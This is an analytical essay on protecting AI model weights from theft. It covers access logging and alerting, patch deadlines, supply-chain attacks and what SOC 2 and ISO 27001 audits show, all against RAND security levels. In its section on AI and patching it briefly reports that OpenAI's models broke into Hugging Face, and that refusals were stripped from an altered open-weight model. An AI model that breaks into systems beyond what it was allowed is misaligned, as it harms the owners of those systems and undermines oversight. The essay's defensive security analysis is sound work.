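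RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, and so would not satisfy SL3's rules against easy copying. But interpretability research is one way to find out whether a model has dangerous tendencies, so a company that slows it down by restricting this software may take longer to discover them.

The usual reply is that most people who use a model don't do this kind of work, and those who do can run their code where the weights are stored instead of taking a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends controlled environments where outside researchers can work with a model without direct access to its weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff do interpretability, training and fine-tuning inside isolated systems that run only tested and approved code. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their draft but don't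 necessarily endorse all of it.

The reply is convincing for testing and ordinary fine-tuning, but less so for exploratory research. A researcher may rewrite a short program twenty times in a day, and waiting for approval each time would be very slow. A more flexible system can be unsafe in ways that are easy to overlook. RAND describes a tool that returns any one weight on request, which someone could run repeatedly until they had the whole model. Its experts gave very different estimates of how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity.

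A company working towards SL2 doesn't have to settle this disagreement. It can let researchers develop their methods on small or openly published models, then give them temporary access to a server that holds the real weights. They could run any code there, but the server would block large transfers to other machines. This would be slower than keeping a personal copy, and a determined insider might still get the weights out a little at a time. But researchers could keep using most of their existing software, and the company would have one research copy to protect instead of twenty.

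## What do access logs catch, and do they catch it in time?

Even if a company lets only 26 people read its weights, the weights could be stolen through one of those 26 accounts. An access log records each use of the files, which gives the company a chance to notice a theft. But a thief needs only one copy, so identifying the thief from the log a week later is too late to prevent the loss.

### What a useful record contains

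SL1 requires a log of which account accessed the weights and when. If the log shows that a researcher's account opened the weight storage at 2:10 a.m., an investigator can't tell from that entry whether the account read a small settings file or the whole model, or whether the researcher was using the account. A more useful record has seven fields.

| Field | What it helps an investigator decide |
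|---|---|
| Identity | Which person's or program's access to suspend |
| Device | Whether the account was on its usual machine |
| File | Which model or checkpoint the thief may have |
| Action | Whether the account read files, changed them or altered permissions |
| Volume | Whether it took a sample or a complete copy |
| Destination | Whether the data stayed on a company server |
| Time | What else the account did before and after |

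SL2 extends the log to all sensitive interactions, such as changes to security settings. This helps because a thief may change a permission days before reading any files. But RAND doesn't list the fields each log entry must include, so a company could log every interaction without recording how much data moved or where it went.

A detailed log can also show what an intruder did not take. Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)* describes a log of access to individual emails, which a company can use to argue that an intruder never reached a particular message. Similarly, an AI company might be able to show that an intruder read only two of a model's 200 files. Without that detail, it would have to assume that the whole model had been taken.

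No single system records all seven fields reliably. The storage service logs which machine received the files, but if that machine is a server inside the company, the service doesn't log any later transfer out of that server. Only network logs, such as a firewall's, record that transfer. If an intruder instead copies the weights from a server's memory, the storage log shows only that the server loaded the model as usual, perhaps weeks earlier.

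### Keeping the log intact

SL2 requires a "write-but-no-edit" store for these records, where programs can add entries but nobody can change old ones. Intruders have reason to tamper with logs. The security company Sophos found logs missing in nearly 42 percent of the attacks it studied from January 2022 to mid-2023, KBI.Media (2023) reported. Attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82 percent of those cases, which is about a third of all the attacks.

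A log store that doesn't allow edits prevents an intruder from wiping past entries, but an intruder with administrator rights may still be able to turn off the system that sends new ones. The company therefore needs an alarm for when a system stops sending entries, and the people who administer the weight storage shouldn't also control its logs.

Logs can also be missing when attackers haven't deleted them. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases up to October 2025, lists missing logs as the second most common weakness, after a lack of MFA. Usually the logs were simply unavailable, but retention problems had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. Firewall logs are the records most likely to show weights leaving the network.

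Keeping logs longer matters most against patient intruders. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of the security firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), describes intruders who used BRICKSTORM malware to stay hidden for nearly 400 days. A company that keeps logs for the standard 90 days could discover such an intruder and have no record of how they got in. RAND gives no retention period for SL1 or SL2.

### Who reads the log, and what can they do?

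Logging only records what happened. Alerting compares new entries with a rule and notifies someone when they match. Blocking refuses a request or cuts a connection. SL2 requires that sensitive interactions "can be reviewed", but doesn't require anyone to review them. It also calls for commercial tools that detect attacks on devices and networks. RAND adds automated detection of unusual activity, such as a jump in outgoing data, only at SL3, and a comprehensive alert system over the access logs at SL4.

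Suppose a researcher's account starts reading a one-terabyte checkpoint at 2:10 a.m. from a server it has never used before. The sign-in is valid. The checkpoint is split into 200 five-gigabyte files, which the account reads one after another.

A rule against reading weights at night would flag this, along with every researcher who works late and every automated job that runs overnight. A rule against reading all the files in a checkpoint would be even worse, because programs have to do that to load the model. If the company's programs load a full checkpoint 400 times a day, that rule would produce 2,800 alarms a week.

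Combining the signs works better. The company could set an alarm for any machine that reads 20 files from a checkpoint and has never loaded a checkpoint before. Innocent causes, such as a team renting new servers or replacing broken ones, might trigger it three times a week. Somebody can investigate that many, but after 150 harmless alarms in a year, they may assume the next is harmless too. A decoy file that no legitimate job reads would cause fewer false alarms, but RAND suggests decoys only from SL3.

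The alarm goes to whoever is on call. That person needs the authority to suspend the account immediately, without a manager's approval. They can then phone the researcher and ask the people who run the servers whether the new machine is part of a planned job. If the researcher confirms making the request, that suggests nobody has stolen the account, but it doesn't show that the researcher is honest, so someone else who knows the project should confirm that the work is genuine.

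At one gigabit per second, the account finishes its twentieth file after about 13 minutes. If the log entries then take five minutes to arrive, and the person on call needs another 15 to wake up, read the alert and suspend the account, it will have copied 250 gigabytes, a quarter of the checkpoint. At ten gigabits per second, the same response comes eight minutes after the account has copied the whole checkpoint.

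Suspending the account automatically when the alert arrived would stop the faster copy a little under halfway through, but it would also interrupt three legitimate jobs a week. A researcher can probably put up with a short delay at night, but customers may notice if the system blocks new machines from loading the model during a surge in demand. The company could exempt the machines that serve customers, but then the system would not automatically block an intruder on one of them.

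### How long copying takes, and how long detection takes

How long a theft takes depends on the connection speed and on how much of the model is worth taking. RAND advises companies setting transfer limits to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its stored size. A thief may be satisfied with compressed weights or only part of the model.

| Amount copied | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
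|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |

Companies usually take much longer than this to discover an intruder. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection, was 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. That is about 150 times as long as it takes to copy a terabyte at one gigabit per second. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase largely to intruders who hide for long periods, often in devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring. The median for espionage cases was 122 days.

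Sophos found a median of only three days. Most of its cases came from customers whose systems it already monitors, and their median was two days, compared with five for companies that called Sophos in to investigate. This suggests that constant monitoring helps, though Sophos sells the monitoring and its customers may differ in other ways. Also, 84 percent of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees.

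Both medians probably make detection look better than it is, because they leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovered. In 48 percent of Mandiant's cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outside party. In ransomware cases that party can be the attacker, but a gang that steals weights for its own use has no reason to tell the victim.

Criminals can also move quickly once they are inside. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to another one (the "breakout time"). In one intrusion, they began taking data four minutes after getting in, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes*.

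Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 incidents, gives a more typical figure for fast attackers, who needed 72 minutes to start taking data. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions and was 285 minutes a year earlier. At one gigabit per second, an intruder who reached the weights that quickly could have a terabyte within three and a half hours of getting in. But attackers often start with whatever data is easiest to reach, and well-restricted weights should take longer to reach.

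The companies disagree about why attacks are getting faster. CrowdStrike credits generative AI, while Sophos found little sign that AI had changed the attacks in its cases. Those cases end in October 2025, and attackers have much better AI tools now.

### Catching an intruder before the copy

Dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, so it includes the time before any copying. In Sophos's cases, attackers typically tried to reach Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts, within 3.4 hours of the attack's start. They took data about 79 hours after it started. That leaves about three days for someone to notice a strange sign-in or a new administrator account and remove the intruder before any data leaves.

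Whether a security team catches an intrusion in time depends on how seriously it takes small alerts. Kutscher reports that criminals who specialise in getting into companies often pass their access on to a second group, which carries out the main attack. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a security team leaves a routine malware alert until morning, a more capable group may have had access all night.

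Defenders have much less time once the data starts moving. Sophos's victims detected the attack 1.87 hours after the data theft. An intruder copying weights at one gigabit per second would have about 840 gigabytes in that time. In ransomware cases, victims may have detected the attack because the attackers started encrypting files, which a weight thief wouldn't need to do.

Sophos found that 79 percent of data theft happened outside business hours. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) points out that reduced staffing makes an interruption less likely at those times. But if business hours run from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, about 70 percent of the week falls outside them, so thefts at random times would produce nearly the same figure. A rule that looks only for activity at night would therefore give the company little evidence of theft, but the company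 still needs someone on duty then.

### The alert that caught Storm-0558

The Storm-0558 case, in which attackers forged sign-in tokens with a stolen Microsoft key, is the best-documented example of what logs can do. The attackers were spies linked to China, not criminals, but their victims depended on the same kinds of records as victims of criminals do. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the attackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations.

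The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023. Its security team had studied which applications normally read staff email and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything unusual. The rule had caused false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks before Microsoft shut them out, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

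The rule used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on June 23 and turned on the extra logging, but the logging recorded only new activity. British investigators had the same problem and couldn't verify what Microsoft told them about earlier access. Paying for the log wasn't enough either, because few organisations analysed it in detail. The Board wants cloud providers to include such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

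The closest parallel to a theft of weights is the theft of Microsoft's key, a valuable secret that the attackers needed to copy only once. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how they got it, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when they had taken it, and it had no logs that could settle the question. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to such keys, analyse the logs continuously, and keep them until at least two years after a key expires. A similar rule for weights would mean keeping the logs for as long as the model was worth stealing, and for some time afterwards.

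Other companies have the evidence but don't put it together in time. Palo Alto Networks reports that signs of an attack were often in the logs, but security teams had to assemble them from several unconnected systems during the attack. Many organisations run 50 or more security products. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells products meant to solve the problem, but Okta's investigators had similar trouble with their own logs in 2023.

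The State Department's alert was still useful after weeks of theft because the spies kept coming back for new email. A thief who has copied a finished model has no need to return. The company can use its logs to work out which account the thief used and which version they took, and to close that route before it finishes its next model. But to stop the theft of the current model, someone has to act on an alert before the copy is complete, and SL2 doesn't require such an alert.

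## How fast must software be patched?

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a company's remote-access gateway may be able to run programs on it without signing in, in which case requiring a security key at sign-in doesn't stop the attack. The usual defence is to install a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. RAND sets a deadline for installing patches at each security level.

| Level | Staff devices | Production systems |
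|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | Up to a month in difficult cases |
| SL2 | 7 days | 21 days |
| SL3, critical fixes only | 2 days | 7 days |

Production systems, which do the company's live work, such as answering customers' questions, get longer deadlines because an update can interrupt the service or break something. Starting at SL2, a machine that misses its deadline loses access until someone updates it. The rule also covers firmware, the built-in software that controls a machine's hardware. RAND offers the SL2 and SL3 figures as examples, so a company could choose somewhat different ones.

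### From discovery to attack

A software flaw can go unnoticed for years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by many Java programs, existed for nearly a decade, according to RAND, and criminals exploited it before it became public.

A security researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, so the vendor can write a patch before announcing the problem. An attacker who finds the flaw first can keep it secret as a zero-day. A 2017 RAND study found that outsiders took a median of five years to discover such a zero-day.

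A patch protects those who install it, but it can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Suppose a program copies part of each incoming request into a 256-byte space in memory without checking the length. The patch adds a check that rejects anything longer. An attacker who compares the old and new versions can see the new check and guess that the old version mishandles long requests. The attacker then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of unpatched machines. Comparing versions is much easier than searching the whole program for an unknown mistake, and it doesn't require the source code, because tools can compare the finished programs.

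Once someone adds an exploit to a toolkit such as Metasploit, even amateurs can use it against machines that still lack the patch. Attackers have exploited flaws in Fortinet's remote-access products within days of a patch. They also exploit flaws that are years old. From 2015 to 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws identified between 2010 and 2012, and they had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. Meeting any of RAND's deadlines would have stopped those attacks.

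RAND's deadlines start when an update comes out, so they help less when the vendor is slow to release one. Microsoft took months to properly patch a flaw called ProxyNotShell, while attackers exploited it on a large scale. A company could have met all of RAND's deadlines during those months and still been open to attack.

### Which deadlines are too slow

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue only after attackers have used it. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 days in 2025. Attackers were therefore using at least half of these flaws within five days of publication.

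If the vendor releases a patch on the day it publishes the flaw, SL1's two-week deadline leaves a laptop unprotected for nine days after the five-day median. SL2's 21-day deadline leaves a production system unprotected for 16 days after it. The seven-day deadlines for staff devices at SL2 and production systems at SL3 are two days longer than the median. Only SL3's two-day deadline for staff devices is shorter.

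The 21-day deadline for production systems is the most worrying. RAND gives these systems more time because they are harder to update, but they are often more exposed than laptops, since many face the internet and an attacker can reach them without tricking an employee.

The five-day median covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are a small minority. RAND counts almost 30,000 flaws rated critical over a decade, or about 3,000 a year, while a crowdsourced database listed at least 186 exploited flaws of any severity from 2022. A company that installs a patch on day 20 is therefore usually in time, because nobody was attacking the flaw. But the company can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

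Kutscher gives a more alarming figure from Mandiant's investigations. The mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was an estimated minus seven days, so exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. But a few extreme cases can greatly shift a mean. If attackers first exploited nine flaws three days after their patches and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the mean would also be minus seven days. The figure shows that zero-days are a serious problem, but it doesn't measure the share of exploited flaws that were attacked before a fix existed.

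Exploits were the starting point in 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches from nearly a hundred contributors, puts the figure at 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for the abuse of stolen credentials. Giving every employee a security key does not stop exploits, which are the most common way in.

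### How long organisations take

Most organisations are slower than SL2 requires. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the KEV flaws in their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, about twice SL2's deadline for production systems.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the patching records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's report. Each instance in the records is one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35 percent of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent seemed likely to stay open indefinitely.

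Abbasi also reports a median of only nine days to close a single instance of a flaw, far less than Verizon's 43. The figures probably differ because Verizon's is for fixing a flaw completely, and the last few machines take the longest. A company with 1,000 affected servers might patch half of them in nine days and need another month to find and patch the rest. An attacker needs only one unpatched server, so the longer figure is a better measure of the company's safety.

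Organisations closed more instances in 2025 than ever before, but the number of instances grew faster, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth may come from changes in whose machines Qualys monitors. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on organisations' inability to keep up with patching than on attackers' use of AI. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff will close the gap and that companies need to automate patching. Qualys sells products that automate patching, but the growing backlog supports the argument.

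A company that met SL2 on every machine would be doing much better than most, but it would still patch too slowly to protect an internet-facing server against many of the flaws that attackers use.

### What AI has changed

By late 2026, AI models could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

CISA (2026) warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Comparing two versions of a program to work out what changed is a well-defined task, and an attacker can have a model do it for every important patch on the day it appears. People skilled enough to do this by hand have to choose which patches are worth their time.

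Data from 2025 show a smaller effect. Verizon found that the median attacker used AI for 15 documented techniques, but mostly to build tools that already existed in some form. Less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware it observed involved uncommon techniques. Kutscher likewise doesn't think breaches became the direct result of AI in 2025, and attributes the vast majority of intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

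Neither finding is a good guide to attacks in late 2026. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* describes as an industry-wide shakeup. If models have since become good at finding new flaws, attackers probably exploit them faster than the 2025 figures indicate.

This is a problem for RAND's classes of attacker, which are based on skill being scarce and expensive. RAND puts the market price of a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up the budget of a professional opportunist (OC2), and an amateur (OC1) couldn't afford one. This fits the experts' view in 2024 that an amateur was far less likely than a crime syndicate to find and exploit a zero-day.

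An amateur with a capable AI model may now do this step as well as the syndicate did then. The amateur might still struggle to move through a large network unnoticed or find a buyer for the weights. But a company can no longer assume that an attacker with a small budget has no zero-days, and SL2 is not designed to stop attackers who have them.

Syndicates also gain from AI that finds zero-days. RAND distinguishes between an attacker with two zero-days and one with 50, because the second can get past monitoring software and several layers of defence that might stop the first. It expected only capable states to have that many. If a gang can use AI to find them cheaply, SL3 may also be too weak against the criminals it is meant to stop.

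AI developers can train models to refuse these requests and ban accounts that make them. These measures give defenders some time, but refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, as the altered DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect shows.

### Defenders have the same models

The main reason for optimism is that defenders can search for flaws with the same tools as attackers. Defenders also have full access to their own source code and can fix flaws before releasing a program. They can test openly, while attackers have to avoid setting off alarms. An AI company is especially well placed because it can use its newest models to check its own systems before outsiders have access to those models.

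However, defenders were slowed down mainly by the work that comes after a flaw is found. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything, and then every user has to install it. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), argues that there are now more reports than people can deal with. It says the backlog forced programmes for reporting flaws to close, including those of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. SL2 requires a bug bounty, so an AI company has to plan for the same flood of reports.

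Each flaw that defenders fix also gives attackers another patch to study. In the short run, better flaw-finding could therefore increase the risk to organisations that take 43 days to install a patch, even if the software eventually becomes safer.

An AI company can do better than that on servers it controls. It can install a patch automatically on a few machines, run tests, extend it to the rest within hours, and go back to the old version if something fails. It has less control over outside vendors' equipment, such as the routers and remote-access gateways where patient intruders often hide.

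### The software that runs AI models

AI companies also depend on software that most businesses don't use. A training framework, such as PyTorch, does the calculations that adjust the weights. A cluster scheduler divides the work among thousands of processors, and an experiment tracker records the settings and results of each run. These programs often run on machines that can read the weights, so a flaw in one of them could let an attacker skip most steps of an ordinary intrusion.

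Researchers wrote many of these tools for convenient use among trusted colleagues. RAND cites a January 2024 report of frequent critical flaws in MLflow, a popular experiment tracker. Patching the tools can be awkward because a new version of a framework may change a training run's results or force the company to stop a run that has been going for weeks. Engineers therefore have good reason to delay the update until the run ends, which could be long after SL2's 21-day limit.

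The best-known attack on this kind of software used ordinary techniques. It targeted Ray, an open-source program that spreads computing jobs across many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a password, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run a program on the cluster. Ray's developers considered this a design choice because they expected people to use Ray only inside a protected network, but some users left it open to the internet.

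In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting such clusters in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo's report, which RAND cites, calls ShadowRay the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. At the time, users had no patch to install, so a company could have updated every machine on schedule and still let strangers run programs on its cluster. Blocking outside connections to Ray could have prevented the attack.

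### When the update is the attack

Modern software consists largely of packages, pieces of reusable code that other people wrote. When a developer asks for one package, a tool called a package manager downloads it and every other package it depends on. If an attacker gets malicious code into any of these packages, the package manager installs that code automatically. The code can then run with the developer's permissions and search for passwords, access keys or model files.

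Attackers may upload a malicious package whose name is a common misspelling of a popular one, which is known as typosquatting. In 2024, PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, briefly stopped accepting new accounts and projects after attackers flooded it with such packages. Attackers may also get malicious code into a package that people already trust. In 2018, someone added code for stealing Bitcoin to a package that the widely used event-stream depended on. Nobody discovered it for nearly two months, and people downloaded it eight million times.

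PyTorch had a similar problem in December 2022. Attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as one that PyTorch kept in its own store. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's experimental daily version got the attackers' package instead. The stable version was not affected.

Fast patching can conflict with avoiding poisoned updates. A company that installs every new version immediately will be among the first to receive a poisoned one, while a company that waits gives others time to discover the problem. Waiting a week would probably have avoided the malicious PyTorch package, but might not have helped with event-stream.

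Waiting too long to patch is also risky. RAND cites a finding that 48 percent of open-source codebases contained at least one known high-risk flaw. In 2024, 11 percent of Java codebases were still vulnerable to Log4Shell, which became public in 2021.

A company can reduce the conflict by treating fixes and new features differently. It could hold routine releases for a week but immediately review and install any patch for a flaw that attackers are already using. The review matters because an attacker can describe a poisoned release as an urgent security fix. SL2 allows this approach because the deadlines it gives in days are for security updates.

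For everything else, the company can record the exact version and digital fingerprint of each approved package and keep copies in its own store. The package manager then rejects any unapproved version. This doesn't help if an approved version is malicious, so the company should first run new packages on a test machine with no credentials or access to weights. The programs that read the weights should use as few outside packages as possible, although RAND requires this only at SL3 and above.

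### When no patch exists

A company can't patch a zero-day, but it can make the vulnerable program harder to reach. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can interact with, and Dowd means that someone who keeps looking will eventually find a flaw in it.

Suppose a company has 30 services open to the internet, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of letting an attacker in through an unknown flaw. The chance that at least one lets an attacker in is about 45 percent. If the company closes 25 of them, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and real services differ a great deal, but closing services reduces the risk even if the company knows nothing about the flaws.

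Network separation limits what an attacker can reach after breaking into one system. The company divides its network into zones and blocks every connection between them that it hasn't specifically allowed. If the public website has no route to the training cluster, an intruder on the web server would have to break into another system before trying a flaw in Ray. Separation is less useful for servers that run the model for customers, because they have to accept requests from outside and also need the weights.

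CISA's directive of June 2026 shows how to decide what to fix first. It binds US federal agencies and sets deadlines of three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The deadline depends on whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control. CyberScoop reports that a flaw that meets all four criteria needs a fix within three days. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Taking a machine off the internet can change the deadline.

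A three-day deadline is feasible because few flaws are that urgent. Paubox, an email security company, reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1 percent of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. An AI company that used this system would patch its most dangerous flaws much faster than SL2 requires and could spend less time on the others. But it shouldn't rely on the KEV catalogue alone, because CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it against someone. Abbasi found that the best organisations predict which flaws attackers will use and start patching before CISA lists them. In 2025, organisations closed 12.1 percent of instances of these flaws that way.

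For the most urgent flaws, CISA also requires agencies to check whether an attacker has already got in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Restarting a machine to install the patch can erase evidence in its memory, so CISA tells agencies to collect that evidence first, apply the patch within 24 hours of the flaw's listing, and report within 72 hours on whether anyone broke in. RAND first asks for frequent checks of this kind at SL3, where it also requires a second layer of security in case a zero-day defeats the first.

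## What do SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates prove?

A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate is decent evidence that a company follows the security procedures it has chosen. Customers usually ask for one of these outside opinions because a company can promise to patch its production systems within 21 days and then miss the deadline for months without their finding out. But the company also decides which systems the audit covers, so a report can be accurate, recent and free of problems and still leave out the servers that hold the weights.

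### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2, which is meant for companies that provide services to others. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a full report has three parts: management's description of the system and its controls, management's written statement that the description is accurate and the controls worked, and an independent accountant's opinion on those claims, with a list of the tests and their results.

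A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period, often six months or a year, while a Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A company that turned on multi-factor authentication the day before that date could pass that part of a Type 1 examination, but a Type 2 auditor would ask what happened in the earlier months.

The accountant judges the controls against AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A report can cover any of the five categories in the title. The criteria are broad, and the company chooses its own controls to meet them. For example, one criterion is that the company grants and removes access according to people's roles, taking least privilege into account. Each criterion has more detailed "points of focus", such as reviewing access "on a periodic basis",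 but the company does not have to address every one. A 2022 update revised some of these points but not the criteria themselves (Colby, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, 2023).

Many of the criteria end with "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come mainly from what the company has promised its customers. An AI company usually promises to protect customers' data and keep its service running. It has less reason to promise that nobody will steal its model, so there may be no commitment about the weights for the auditor to test. The company can include the weights under the confidentiality category, because AICPA lets companies designate trade secrets and intellectual property as confidential.

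When a test finds that a control did not work as described, the auditor records an exception. The auditor's opinion can still be favourable if the auditor considers the failure minor or thinks another control made up for it, so a customer needs to read the test results as well as the opinion. The public can't see these results, because companies may share SOC 2 reports only with people who know enough about the system to interpret them, such as customers and regulators. A SOC 2 logo on a website does not show which systems the auditor examined or how many exceptions there were.

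Some documents that companies present as SOC 2 reports are not genuine. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by Linford & Co, an accounting firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, describes a supplier that had written its own. The document had a system description, a list of controls and a statement from management, but no auditor had signed it.

### Testing one control

Suppose a company's report includes the control "access to production is reviewed quarterly", and the examination covers a full year. An auditor might test this control in four steps.

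1. The auditor finds out which systems the company counts as production.
2. For a sample of the reviews, perhaps two of the four, the auditor asks for the list of accounts that the reviewer used. The auditor also checks that the list came directly from the system, since a spreadsheet that someone maintains by hand may leave accounts out.
3. The auditor checks who carried out each review and when, and whether people approved their own access.
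4. If the reviewer marked any accounts for removal, the auditor checks that they lost access soon afterwards.

The control passes if the sampled reviews have dated approvals and the company removed the accounts it had marked for removal. If the company has no record of one of those reviews, the auditor reports an exception. The control may still pass if a manager approves every name without thinking, because the records look much the same as those of a careful review.

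Sampling can also miss a failure. If the company skipped one of its four reviews and the auditor picks two at random, the chance of picking the missing one is 50 percent. Larger samples are good for finding frequent mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the company granted access 400 times during the year and the auditor checks 25 of those grants. If 20 of the 400 lacked proper approval, the chance of finding at least one is about 73 percent. If only one did, the chance is about 6 percent. Missing one bad approval in 400 hardly affects a judgment about whether the company usually follows its procedures, but that approval could have given a thief access to the weights.

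Even if a company does its quarterly access reviews perfectly, someone who changes jobs the day after one can keep their old access for nearly three months, and copying the weights may take only hours. Reviews also can't detect an attacker using a legitimate account. The service account in the 2023 Okta breach was supposed to have access to support cases, so a reviewer would have had no reason to remove that access.

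### How the weights fall outside a clean report

The word "production" causes the biggest problem for model weights. Suppose the invented laboratory of 300 people, before it tightened its rules, counts only the service its customers use as production. The 12 engineers who maintain that service and the 20 infrastructure administrators can sign in to it. The auditor tests the reviews of those 32 accounts and finds no exceptions.

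The same weights are also on a research cluster, where 180 people can read them. The company's description of its system doesn't mention the cluster because customers never use it. An attacker who takes over the account of any of the other 148 people can copy the model without touching a machine the auditor examined. Nobody lied in the report, and customers may have learned what they needed to know about the safety of their own data.

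A company can also exclude its suppliers' controls from its report, which accountants call the carve-out method. If it rents servers from a cloud provider and excludes that provider's controls, customers have to read the provider's report as well. This is a reasonable way to avoid auditing a large cloud company hundreds of times, but attackers can exploit weaknesses that neither report covers. In October 2026, criminals reached Fireworks's research machines through a cloud provider.

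SOC for Cybersecurity, another AICPA examination, would suit model weights better than SOC 2. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, it generally covers the whole organisation's security programme, including controls that outside companies operate, and anyone may read the report. A company can still narrow it to one system or business unit. An AI company that wanted to reassure the public about its weights could commission this examination or simply add the research cluster to its SOC 2 description.

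### How ISO 27001 works

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to manage its security. India has adopted the current text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Management Systems — Requirements* (2023).

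Under ISO 27001, a company first decides which parts of its business its security management system covers. It then lists the risks to the information there, estimates how likely and harmful each one is, and names a person responsible for it. The company also sets its own rule for which risks it can accept. Suppose an AI company acts only on high risks, and it rates the theft of its weights by a criminal gang as a "medium" risk because it considers the theft very harmful but unlikely. The company would then accept that risk. An auditor could question the rating, since the standard requires a realistic estimate and a consistent method, but the standard doesn't require the company to reach any particular conclusion.

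The company chooses controls for the risks it decides to reduce and compares them with Annex A, a list at the end of the standard. According to ISO, which co-publishes the standard, the list has 93 controls covering organisation, people, physical security and technology. It helps companies notice anything they have forgotten. They can leave out controls they don't need and add others from elsewhere.

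The company records the results in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company considers necessary, why it chose them, and whether it has put each one in place. The statement also gives a reason for each Annex A control the company left out. For anyone worried about weights, the statement is much more useful than the certificate, because a company can be certified before it has put all of its chosen controls in place.

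Separate certification companies issue ISO 27001 certificates, not ISO itself. A national accreditation body may check that these companies are competent, but accreditation is voluntary, so a customer should look up both the certificate and the company that issued it, for example in the International Accreditation Forum's database. *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, by the certification company NSF, describes a three-year cycle of yearly audits, the last of which determines whether the certificate is renewed. The certificate's date and edition also matter, because companies had until October 31, 2025, to move to the 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

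Companies cannot skip the management requirements in the main part of ISO 27001. They have to audit themselves at planned intervals, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems they find. A certificate is therefore better evidence that someone is looking after security than that any particular defence is strong. The introduction describes the standard as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements".

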